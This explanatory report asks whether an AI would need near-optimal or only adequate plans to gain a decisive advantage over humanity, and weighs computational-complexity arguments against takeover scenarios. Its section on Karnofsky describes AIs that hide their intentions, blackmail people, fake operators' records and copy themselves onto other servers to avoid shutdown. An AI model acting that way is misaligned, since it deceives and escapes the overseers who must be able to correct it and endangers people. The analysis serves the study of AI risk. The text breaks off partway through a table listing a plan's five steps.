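# Whether an AI would need near-optimal plans, or only adequate ones, to gain a decisive advantage over humanity

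## What makes a plan optimal, near-optimal or adequate

Many accounts of the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) include a takeover, in which one or more AIs gain so much power that people can no longer stop them. Some critics of these accounts conclude that no AI, however clever, could plan a takeover well, because the computation needed to find the best plan grows beyond any computer's reach. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, treats computational complexity, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, as a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intuitions about "intelligence". The usual reply is that an AI would need only a plan good enough to beat human defenders. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, similarly objects that the complexity argument depends on the assumption that an AI needs exact answers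 to the hardest cases. The critics answer that a plan that is only good enough leaves gaps that defenders can use, and that the limits on computation matter most for long plans that meet resistance.

### Decisive advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) quotes his definition of it as a lead, in technology or otherwise, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This report uses "decisive advantage" to mean a lead in power large enough that the rest of the world could no longer stop its holder from getting its way. The holder need not be an AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies the idea to whichever actor first develops sufficiently advanced AI, and who might then neutralise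 every rival's defences with few resources and little risk.

Such a lead is relative to what others can do. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, Sotala (2018) says in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that the level of offensive skill with biological weapons that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are.

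*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines a decisive advantage more strictly, as a position in which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The plan for reaching that position need not be as secure as the position itself. Opponents can still win while the plan is under way, but a flawed plan that happens to succeed leaves the AI in the same position as a flawless one.

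Decisive advantage is also distinct from human extinction, and either can occur without the other. In Barrett and Baum's model, an AI improves itself, gains decisive advantage, and then, in a separate step, uses it to cause a catastrophe, which might be extinction. They assume that the mere existence of an AI with such an advantage is not a catastrophe, but they grant that this is contestable. By contrast, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome in its own right, in which humanity permanently loses any real influence over its long-term future, though people may live on and even prosper. They hold that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in widely scattered places and some may adapt even after severe disruption.

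An attack that destroyed both civilisation and the attacker would leave nobody with an advantage. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from every later attack. Sotala uses a separate term, "major strategic advantage", for enough power to put human society at risk of a catastrophe, which he defines as serious global harm with ten million or more deaths. So a plan good enough to do terrible damage may not be nearly good enough to gain a decisive advantage.

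### Maximising and satisficing

Maximising means searching for the best option, while satisficing means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisfice" in the 1950s. One of his examples was a person selling a house who decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer to reach it.

Finding an adequate plan can take far less searching than finding the best one. Suppose a planner draws candidate plans at random, and a share *s* of all plans is adequate. On average, the planner examines 1/*s* plans before finding an adequate one. If one plan in a thousand is adequate, that means about a thousand plans, however many there are in total. A maximiser with nothing to guide its search would have to examine every plan. But if only one plan in 10³⁰ is adequate, random search for an adequate plan is hopeless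 too. The concept of satisficing doesn't settle how rare adequate takeover plans are, which is an empirical question.

A satisficer also needs a way to recognise a good enough option. The house seller can read the price on an offer, but a planner has to estimate the chance that a plan will work, and the estimate may be badly wrong. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from long-term strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. If takeover plans belong with long-term strategy, an AI might have an adequate plan and be unable to tell it from an inadequate one.

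### Hard problems and approximate answers

Much of the vocabulary of the complexity argument comes from puzzles without an opponent. The best known is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 tours, or 181,440 for ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. Some methods are faster than checking every tour, but in the worst case the running time of every known method that guarantees the shortest tour still grows explosively with the number of cities.

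Complexity theorists distinguish feasible from infeasible by how running time grows with the problem size *n*. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, by Aaronson, sets out the convention that a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if the time grows at least exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Aaronson notes that when *n* is 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer had checked 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. He concedes that the convention can mislead, because a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be much faster than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

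The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, as with a completed Sudoku. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nearly all researchers assume that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

NP-hardness concerns methods that solve every instance of a problem exactly. If P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, even a superintelligence has no efficient, deterministic method of this kind for an NP-hard problem, but *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that this has any practical bearing on what an AI or a person can do. The hardest instance of a given size can be far harder than the typical cases that come up in practice. Gwern cites travelling salesman instances of up to 85,900 cities that people have solved exactly, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the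 world that was, by 2007, within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

But "no practical bearing" is too strong when an adversary chooses the instances. Gwern gives the example of Quicksort, a popular method for sorting lists. It usually runs faster than merge sort, but on some lists its running time grows with the square of the length, and an attacker can overload a server by sending it such lists. Defenders who could steer an AI's planning towards its worst cases could slow it down in a similar way, but they would first have to find those cases, which may be no easier than the planning itself.

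The other way round NP-hardness is to give up exactness. An approximation ratio is a guaranteed bound on how far a method's answer can fall short of the best one. For the travelling salesman such a guarantee exists when distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct way from one city to another is never longer than the way through a third. Nicos Christofides described a fast method in 1976 whose tour is then at most 50% longer than the shortest. It works like this:

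1. Join all the cities by the shortest network of roads that has no loops. This network is no longer than the best tour, because the best tour minus one leg would also join all the cities without a loop.
2. Some cities now have an odd number of roads. Pair those cities off and add a road between each pair, keeping the total length of the new roads as small as possible. The new roads add at most half the length of the best tour. (Follow the best tour but skip all the other cities, and the result is a ring through the odd ones. Alternate legs of the ring give two ways to pair them off, and the shorter way is at most half the ring.)
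3. Every city now has an even number of roads, so a traveller can use each road exactly once and end at the start. Wherever this route would return to a city, go straight on to the next new one. By the triangle inequality the shortcut adds no length.

The total is at most 1 + ½ = 1.5 times the length of the best tour, and the method achieves this without computing the best tour. The guarantee depends on the triangle inequality. For arbitrary distances, no efficient method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. Accepting an approximate answer therefore makes some hard problems easy and leaves others as hard as before, and each problem needs its own proof to show which kind it is.

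An approximation ratio alone doesn't determine whether an answer is adequate. If the shortest tour is 1,000 km, Christofides' method returns one of at most 1,500 km. That tour is certain to be adequate for a driver with fuel for 1,600 km, but a driver with fuel for 1,200 km has to measure it to find out.

### Plans that meet an opponent

A map does not change in response to the route. Defenders do change in response to a plan, which is why complexity theorists have separate hardness results for games. It is also why a plan has no single quality comparable to the length of a tour. Take three invented plans, each with a chance of success that depends on whether the defence is routine or alerted:

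| Plan | Chance against routine defence | Chance against alerted defence | Chance against the defenders' best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A best response is the defence, or the attack, that does best against a known opponent. Defenders who knew that Plan A was coming would go on alert and cut its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1. An attacker would choose Plan A if it knew the defence was routine, and Plan B if it knew the defence was on alert.

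The optimal plan is the one with the highest chance of success when the defenders respond as well as they can. Here that is B, at 0.5. Choosing between the plans at random would not improve on this, because shifting any probability from B to A or C lowers the chance of success against an alerted defence. A plan's exploitability is the optimal plan's chance of success minus its own, when the defenders respond as well as they can to each. For A, this is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

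A near-optimal plan has a chance of success within a small stated margin of the optimal plan's when the defenders respond as well as they can. An adequate plan reaches a chosen bar against the defenders it actually meets, even if it is far from optimal. If the bar is a 0.5 chance of success, plan A is adequate only against a routine defence, B is adequate against both a routine and an alerted defence, and C is adequate against neither. Judged by exploitability, C is closer to the optimum than A, even though A is the plan most likely to succeed against defenders who suspect nothing. A plan can be close to optimal or adequate without being both. Even the optimal plan, B, is inadequate against an alerted defence if the bar is 0.6, as is every other plan in the table.

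An attacker often will not know whether the defence will be on alert. Let *q* be the chance that it is. Plan A succeeds with chance 0.9 − 0.8*q*, and Plan B with chance 0.6 − 0.1*q*. A is better if *q* is below 3/7, or about 0.43, and it meets the bar of 0.5 if *q* is no higher than 0.5. The exploitability of 0.4 measures what A stands to lose if the defenders know what is coming and can act on it in time. It does not measure how likely they are to do so, which matters a great deal for the choice between A and B.

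The table also leaves out the money and attention that alertness requires. If it required neither, the defenders should always be on alert, because alertness never does worse for them than routine. Defenders who stand down to save money or attention give Plan A a chance to work.

Whether a plan is adequate depends on the opponent it must beat and the probability of success it must reach, and both are open to dispute. Barak and Edelman argue that the right opponents to imagine are people with AI tools of their own, since people who had such tools would use them to defend themselves. A plan that is adequate against unaided people may fail against them. The required probability of success can also vary. Sotala describes a case in which an AI would not wait for excellent odds. If several AIs are each preparing to act, one of them may do best to move early on slim odds, because its odds would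 be even slimmer once a rival had moved. An AI in that position might require only a 0.3 probability of success, which would make Plan C adequate.

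## The argument that an AI needs only plans that beat human defenders

The usual reply to the complexity argument starts from the fact that limits on computation apply to human defenders too. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) makes this point briefly. The survey is about whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, contains every problem in NP. If it does not, the limit would apply to all classical digital computation, and plausibly to human brains. Aaronson writes that robots could still take over the world, because they would not have to solve every NP problem efficiently. They would only have to be smarter than people, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. Heuristics are rules of thumb that usually work but are not guaranteed to.

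In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson says that robots could overtake people even if P ≠ NP. The robots would still lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery, as people do today. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

### The complexity argument step by step

Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark as part of a longer attack, aimed mainly at the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that the difficulty of designing minds grows too steeply for AI to improve itself explosively. Gwern fills in the steps that an argument of this kind needs:

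1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. An agent can solve such a task only when the problem is small.
3. If so, the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
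7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. The arrival of intelligent AIs will therefore have only small consequences in total.

The argument needs every premise to be true. Gwern grants that the conclusion would then follow, but considers each of the first five premises doubtful or false and also disputes the seventh.

The conclusion is much broader than a sceptic about takeovers needs, though. Someone could expect AI to transform medicine and industry and still doubt that it could plan a takeover, because people would be trying to stop it. So Gwern's objections apply to takeovers only as far as they apply to planning against opposition.

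### Ways round a hard problem

Gwern disputes the first premise with examples of NP-hard problems that people solve in practice. They include the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability (SAT), the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Programs routinely solve large instances of SAT in computer security and theorem proving.

Some planning problems can also be translated into SAT. Gwern cites 2012 work by Rintanen, whose program did this for benchmark problems. One of them, from an airport benchmark, had 13,840 possible actions. The program found a plan covering 85 time steps by solving a SAT problem with 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million conditions. So planning can be feasible even when the number of possible plans is huge. But the benchmark came with a complete list of actions and their effects, which an AI trying to overpower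 governments would not have, and nobody was trying to stop the plan.

Gwern also recommends randomised methods, which are often faster but may return a wrong answer or none. Repetition makes such failures rare. If a method misses the right answer half the time, the chance that 50 independent runs all miss it is less than one in 10¹⁵. However, randomness probably does not let a planner solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Aaronson describes a conjecture that randomised methods can efficiently solve only the problems that non-random methods already can.

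Approximation is more promising. Gwern points out that the last fraction of a percentage point of optimality can take an enormous amount of computation, which a planner can save by accepting a slightly worse plan. This applies even to Naam's own example, chemistry, where the exact physics is intractable and chemists use approximations.

Aaronson is more cautious about good-enough answers than his remark about robots might suggest. People often argue that P versus NP matters little because they can almost always find good-enough solutions in practice. He replies that this is true in some cases and false in others. For many NP problems, including the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation unless P = NP. He also thinks that practical experience is biased, because people don't attempt searches they know are hopeless.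 Presumably nobody would use brute force to look for a billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, so nobody records the failure. Success with delivery routes and airport benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about kinds of planning that nobody has seriously tried to automate.

A planner can also make a problem easier by changing its environment. A warehouse robot may navigate less well than a human worker, but its owners can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Gwern extends the idea to unstable processes, which an agent may be able to control even if it can't predict them. For example, a hypothetical AI that couldn't predict how a government would respond to a crisis might cut off the government's communications first. This would take less computation but require access to the network, which the AI might not have.

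### What a small lead is worth

Complexity classes leave out "constant factors", such as hardware speed and code quality. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster. Gwern argues that an agent with better code and specialised chips could solve problems two or even ten times as large, which would be hard to call a slight improvement. An AI could also acquire more hardware, whereas Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing.

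How much extra speed helps depends on how fast a problem's difficulty grows with its size, *n*. Suppose an AI has a million times as much computing power as its opponents. If the best method takes *n*² steps, the AI can solve problems 1,000 times larger than they can. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps, the AI can increase *n* by only about 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If its opponents can solve problems up to *n* = 100, the AI can therefore reach about 120, and reaching 200 would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times their computing power. So where difficulty is exponential and no shortcut exists, the sceptics are right that a much more powerful agent can solve only slightly larger problems.

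Gwern's case then depends on how much a slight lead matters, and in a competition it can matter a great deal. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its routes would gain a major advantage over its rivals, because shipping profit margins are only a few per cent of revenue. Small improvements also multiply when an outcome depends on several factors. A firm that did 10% better at each of five stages would end up about 61% ahead (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

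Gwern suggests that as animal brains grew, each added neuron brought less intelligence than the one before. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons and a cat about 760 million, but the cat isn't obviously eleven times as clever. Yet humans, with about 86 billion, came to control the planet and drove many other species to extinction. Neuron count alone can't explain this, because elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, though Gwern attributes much of that number to the demands of a huge body.

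The example that Gwern works out in numbers is a chess match between Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882 on the Elo scale, and Komodo, a program with a rating of 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula converts the gap of 476 points into Komodo's expected score per game:

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

Gwern reads this as a forecast that Komodo would win about 94% of its games. But an expected score counts each draw as half a point, so it is not a win rate. A score of 0.94 could come from 94 wins and 6 losses in a hundred games, or from 88 wins, 12 draws and no losses.

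For a match of five games, Gwern gives Komodo a 99.8% chance of winning. That is correct if there are no draws and the games are independent. Komodo then loses the match only if it loses three, four or five games, and the chance of this is

10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.002

If Komodo instead draws 12% of its games and loses none, it fails to win the match only when all five games are draws, about once in 40,000 matches. The slip about draws exaggerates how often Komodo wins a game but hardly affects the conclusion about the match. The rating gap has also widened since 2016. TechSpot gives the program Stockfish a rating of around 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.99 per game. These figures are rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

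The match format helps the stronger side, since Komodo can lose two games out of five and still win. If a plan needed all five of its steps to succeed, a 0.94 chance at each step would give only a 0.73 chance overall. The chess example therefore supports Gwern's argument only for takeover plans that can survive a setback.

The complexity argument also assumes that if each AI matters little on its own, many AIs together matter little too. Gwern objects that software is easy to copy. A society has to draw on millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more to produce a world-champion Go player, whereas anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero, a Go-playing AI, to another computer. Even AIs that were no better than people at any single task might transform the world if there were billions of them.

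### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough copies of them to outnumber people and command more resources. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks superintelligence would make this easier, but his argument does not require it, and so does not require superhuman planning.

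His estimate of the number of copies uses figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the world, and how much to run it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

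10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks that this could soon bring their number into the billions. In an interview with him, 80,000 Hours describes a world with enough hardware for tens or hundreds of billions of such machines, which would then do most of the world's thinking.

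The estimate depends on several assumptions. Karnofsky imagines a single system, arriving around 2036, that can do almost any intellectual work a person could do remotely by computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing power available in 2036. He says the report's central assumptions would give even more copies, because the AI would arrive later, when more computing power was available. But if running a copy took 10¹⁵ operations per second and nothing else changed, only about 30 million copies could run for a year. That is still a very large workforce, though less than 1% of the world's working-age population.

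The AIs would also have to avoid being switched off. Karnofsky suggests that they would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, just as a discontented population may wait for a good moment to revolt. Meanwhile, they might recruit people through promises or blackmail, and have them rent servers and buy property. They might also fake the records of the company running them, so that they appeared to be doing ordinary work. From a safe base, they could make money, develop weapons and break into other computers. Even if people kept the number of AIs small as a precaution, a single AI that escaped could multiply by copying itself onto other servers.

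This is still a plan, even if no step requires superhuman ability. 300 million copies barely help with a problem whose difficulty grows as 2ⁿ, since they raise the largest n the AIs can solve by only about 28. The copies do help with work that can be split up, such as searching many computer systems for security holes. But any copy that misbehaves too early may alert the defenders. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind. He thinks people would see some warning signs but might not stop the danger in time, as governments sometimes fail to stop a revolution.

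A more serious weakness is that his calculation counts all the AIs on one side. He assumes that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so for later posts. Some readers object that when many companies and governments have AI, none of them can overpower the rest. He replies that a balance between companies would not help if the AIs were willing to work together against people. That follows, but if most of them stayed loyal to their users, much of the extra population would belong to the defence, as Barak and Edelman expect. Computational complexity has no bearing on whether the AIs would unite against people or stay loyal.

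### An opponent far beyond human ability

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume much more about the AI's abilities. They hold that a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. A Lawfare review of the book describes the contest as one between a superintelligence and all 8.3 billion people alive today.

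The sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for this outcome. Its online supplement, *We'd Lose*, lists the questions the chapter takes up, including how an AI confined to a computer could threaten anyone and whether the authors rely on technology that the laws of physics rule out. The supplement also explains why trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs would be risky, and discusses technologies that such an AI might realistically develop.

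Technology matters to the argument because an attack that would fail with today's weapons might work with a new weapon that the defenders couldn't counter. The chapter also addresses whether a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage. If it did, the defenders would have longer to notice what was happening and develop their own technology.

In Karnofsky's summary of Bostrom's version of this case, the AI makes better plans than people could imagine and also avoids any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. Avoiding such attempts requires another ability, which is judging how good a plan is before acting on it. An AI with merely adequate plans might manage without that ability if it could survive its mistakes, but if its first failure would end its chances, it would need to know which of its plans were adequate.

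The comparison with chess supports the claim that an AI could outplay people by a wide margin. It gives weaker support to the claim that an AI could take over, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces and play by known rules. An AI in conflict with humanity might start with no army or territory, and its opponents could change the rules by shutting down data centres or disconnecting networks.

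### When being better is enough

In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, a student of complexity theory who posts as lazygraduatestudent defends a position between Gwern's and Naam's. The student accepts that worst cases and constant factors weaken many complexity arguments, but thinks that some problems really are hard in practice, such as working out who would win from a random Go position, and by how much, if both sides played perfectly. The student says a quantum computer built from the whole galaxy might not finish one instance before the heat death of the universe. But the student argues that an AI doesn't need to solve Go to beat people decisively, because people can't solve it either.

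Gwern calls this a "cute reversal" and replies that it does not refute Naam's position. If AIs cannot solve harder problems than people can, Naam could still claim that everyone is equally powerful. But Go programs beat the best human players without having solved the game, so two players who are both far from perfect can still be very unequal.

The student's point works for Go because both players have the same task, and any advantage in skill counts directly towards winning. In cryptography, a person who encrypts a message only has to follow a procedure, while an attacker without the key has to solve a problem that cryptographers chose for its difficulty. An AI could be much better than any human codebreaker and still fail to read the message. The student imagines two people with simple devices, connected by a wire, that can only edit and encrypt text. If the encryption is sound, even a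 superintelligence could not read their messages unless it got access to one of the devices.

Gwern replies that attackers rarely need to break the encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted computers in the mail to plant bugs, and tapped the private cables of companies such as Google. An AI might likewise send a drone to pick up the sounds or radio signals that a computer gives off. The student answers that the AI would need a drone, and that defenders who know an attack requires physical access know what to prevent. Gwern compares this to knowing that the way to make money on Wall Street is to buy low and sell high.

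Both have a point. The NSA's methods show that a mathematically secure code does little to protect people who use it on insecure machines, but also that an attacker who can't solve the hard problem needs equipment and access to get round it, and risks discovery. The NSA had the budget and legal powers of a state, while an AI at the start of a takeover might have neither.

A takeover would probably involve some contests like Go, which the more skilful side usually wins, and some like cryptography, in which a weaker defender can hold out. Being "better than people" is a good test of whether the AI's plan is adequate in the first kind of contest, but not in the second, where less clever defenders can still win. The student also suggests that some tasks may be impossible for any intelligence, including accurately predicting how the world will respond to an AI's political manoeuvres. If a takeover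 plan depended on such a prediction, an AI that predicted politics better than any person might still not predict it well enough.

### The missing premise

Aaronson and Gwern refute the argument that an AI is harmless because it cannot compute the best takeover plan. But this doesn't show that an adequate plan exists or that an AI could find one. Consistent with this, Gwern concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what any agent can do, and show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. To show either that computational limits constrain AI or that an AI could win, one would have to trace how algorithms lead to abilities and resources, and how those lead to military and other outcomes.

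To conclude that an AI could gain a decisive advantage, the argument must also assume that the AI could find, recognise and carry out, with the resources it can get, at least one plan that is adequate against the defenders it would actually meet. Superhuman skill makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. An AI might be the best planner in the world even when every plan within its reach has a negligible chance of success.

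If Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies each examined one random plan a minute for a year, they would examine about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ plans. They could expect to find an adequate one if at least one plan in 10¹⁴ were adequate. Heuristics could greatly improve the odds by steering the search towards promising plans, but they would not help if no adequate plan existed.

Human dominance over other animals is some evidence that a lead in intelligence can produce overwhelming power. Humans gained that power without anyone planning the whole process, which counts against the idea that it requires near-optimal plans. But the process took many generations, and the other species could not work out what was happening and organise a defence.

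AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions two ways an AI might gain enough power. It might become exceptionally intelligent, or its power might come from "highly destructive ideas being available to minds only mildly beyond our own". Yudkowsky and Soares's case fits the first possibility. In the second, a modest lead in intelligence would be enough to find a dangerous plan, and the outcome would depend mainly on whether defenders with similar AI tools found the idea, and a defence against it, in time.

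## The argument that intractable steps block takeover plans

A sceptic can accept that an AI needs only an adequate plan and still doubt that it could find one. Every plan that could defeat humanity might contain a step the AI couldn't work out in a reasonable time, and handling the other steps cleverly wouldn't make up for it. This argument grew out of an older one about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself.

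### Naam's 70% figure

Naam made the older argument in two guest posts for the science fiction author Charlie Stross. His example was computational chemistry, which calculates how molecules behave. In passages quoted by Gwern, Naam says that chemists began this work in the 1950s and now get trillions of times more computing power per dollar. They still find it hard, he says, because the work grows steeply with the size of the problem. Even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take time that grows with the square of the problem's size.

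Suppose that designing a mind is like this. Naam concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure follows if a designer of intelligence *I* can do *I* units of work, and a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units to design. For an AI of intelligence 2:

*N*² = 2, so *N* = √2 ≈ 1.41, and 1.41 / 2 ≈ 0.71

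But on these assumptions a team of intelligence 1 could design only a mind of intelligence 1, and Naam supposes that it has just built one of intelligence 2. A chart in his second post, by a reader named Paul Baumbart, avoids the inconsistency by assuming that intelligence 1 can create intelligence 2. Then *N*² = 4*I*, and the generations run

1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → …

Each AI designs a better one, but the gains shrink and the series never passes 4 times the intelligence of the original team. If difficulty grows exponentially, as *e*ᴺ, the limit is about 3.1 times. Naam says almost any non-linear difficulty rules out a runaway. That is right for this model, but the limit can be very high. If difficulty grows as *N*^1.1, barely steeper than a straight line, the series levels off at 2,048 times.

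Naam's argument was against runaway self-improvement, not takeover. An AI that stopped improving at four times the intelligence of its makers might still be dangerous to them. Gwern adds that an AI could always make a successor exactly as intelligent as itself by copying itself. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the dispute to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

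Naam accepts that AI smarter than people is possible in principle, but in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, he argues that on NP-hard problems "exponentially more computing power gets you something like linear progress". Dvorsky replies that an AI past some threshold might do great damage quickly without enormous processing power. Naam also worries about technology running out of control, but there he relies on firewalls, spam filters and other defensive tools rather than on an attack being too hard to compute. Dvorsky thinks a superintelligence could hack such tools.

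By September 2026, Naam was arguing from measurements. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's models finished research tasks of under 15 minutes without human help only 86% of the time. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running many agents in parallel increases speed much more than the ability to solve harder problems. If so, Karnofsky's millions of copies would be better at doing a lot of work than at finding a plan that no single copy could find.

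More recent evidence points to some acceleration. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied research at the AI company Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast by October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing was growing even faster. Even if METR is right, Naam could be right about the runaway, since progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate.

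### Two years for one material

In 2023 a computational physicist applied the argument to takeover. The physicist observed that an AI with internet access can look up every law of physics that matters in daily life, but may have far too little computing power to predict from those laws what a particular object will do. An AI plotting in secret would have even less to spare. If it spent half its computing power on modelling proteins, its owners might delete it for being slow, or investigate and discover the plot.

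The physicist's main example is how long it would take to calculate the band gap of an arbitrary new material to within 1%. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs.

In principle, one equation gives the answer. But every electron interacts with every other, so an exact calculation has to cover all the combinations of positions that the electrons could take. With *N* electrons and *K* grid points along each dimension of space, this makes *K*^(3*N*) terms. For the 28 electrons in a unit of salt and only ten points per dimension, there are 10⁸⁴ terms, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. A rough one, called LDA, treats the electrons as if they were spread evenly, and its running time grows as *N*³. A better one, called GW, takes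 time that grows as *N*⁴. If a 128-core supercomputer needs one minute for a rough calculation with 100 electrons, the times are:

| Electrons | Rough method (LDA) | Better method (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | about 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

These figures are illustrations rather than timings of real programs, because they assume that the two methods differ only in how their running time grows. They still show that a problem can be impractical to solve without being NP-hard, since theorists conventionally class both methods as efficient.

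An AI with a thousand times the computing power could finish the two-year calculation in about 17 hours, but more hardware wouldn't make either method more accurate. The rough method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. The better one misses by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No method that runs in a practical time can guarantee accuracy to within 1% for every material, and the physicist sees no reason to assume that a smarter mind must find one.

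Readers of the analysis pointed to AlphaFold, an AI that predicts how proteins fold. The physics of folding is also too complex to calculate exactly, but AlphaFold did far better than earlier methods by learning from known structures. The physicist replied that AlphaFold's predictions are still imperfect, and that success with one problem doesn't show how accurately a different one can be approximated. AlphaFold also learned from proteins that evolution had produced, which may be easier to predict than proteins that nobody has seen. Its success shows that experts can badly underestimate approximation, but gives little reason to expect the same gain for every problem.

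The 1% test is also harder than an attacker's task, because it requires a method that works for any material, while an attacker can choose a material whose properties somebody has already measured. Even the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, has easy cases. No program can answer it correctly in every case, but programmers can easily prove that many particular programs stop.

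Engineers also manage with rough answers. Someone looking for a new material might start with hundreds or thousands of candidates, discard 90% of them using a quick simulation, test the rest with a more accurate one, and make the last few in a laboratory. A simulation that is off by 20% may be good enough for this if the engineer can accept that a few of the materials made will fail.

Some problems can't be solved by calculation because information is missing. The physicist imagines an AI that chats with an employee for a week and then has to guess the employee's password on its first attempt, using only the chat log. The AI could try to work out which passwords such a person was likely to choose. But if the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and nothing in the log relates to that name, no amount of computing power will reveal it.

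Readers answered that the AI would look for a bug in the computer system instead. The physicist agreed that this would be smarter, but said the example was meant only to show that an AI may want to do something it can't compute. Even if there is a good way around one hard problem, that doesn't show that every hard problem has one.

### Five steps of one plan

The physicist then examined Yudkowsky's "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone, meaning a plan that such an AI should at least be able to match. The physicist divided the plan into five steps and asked whether each could succeed in the first few tries with almost no experimentation.

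| Step | Could it work in the first few tries? |
|---|---|
| 1. Persuade people to do some physical work without suspecting anything | Yes, though some risk of discovery would remain |
| 2. Design a working factory on the scale of molecules | Unlikely |
| 3. Use it to build a more advanced factory | Not without mistakes, but mistakes here would cost little |
| 4. Use that to make a weapon that works on everyone | Probably not |
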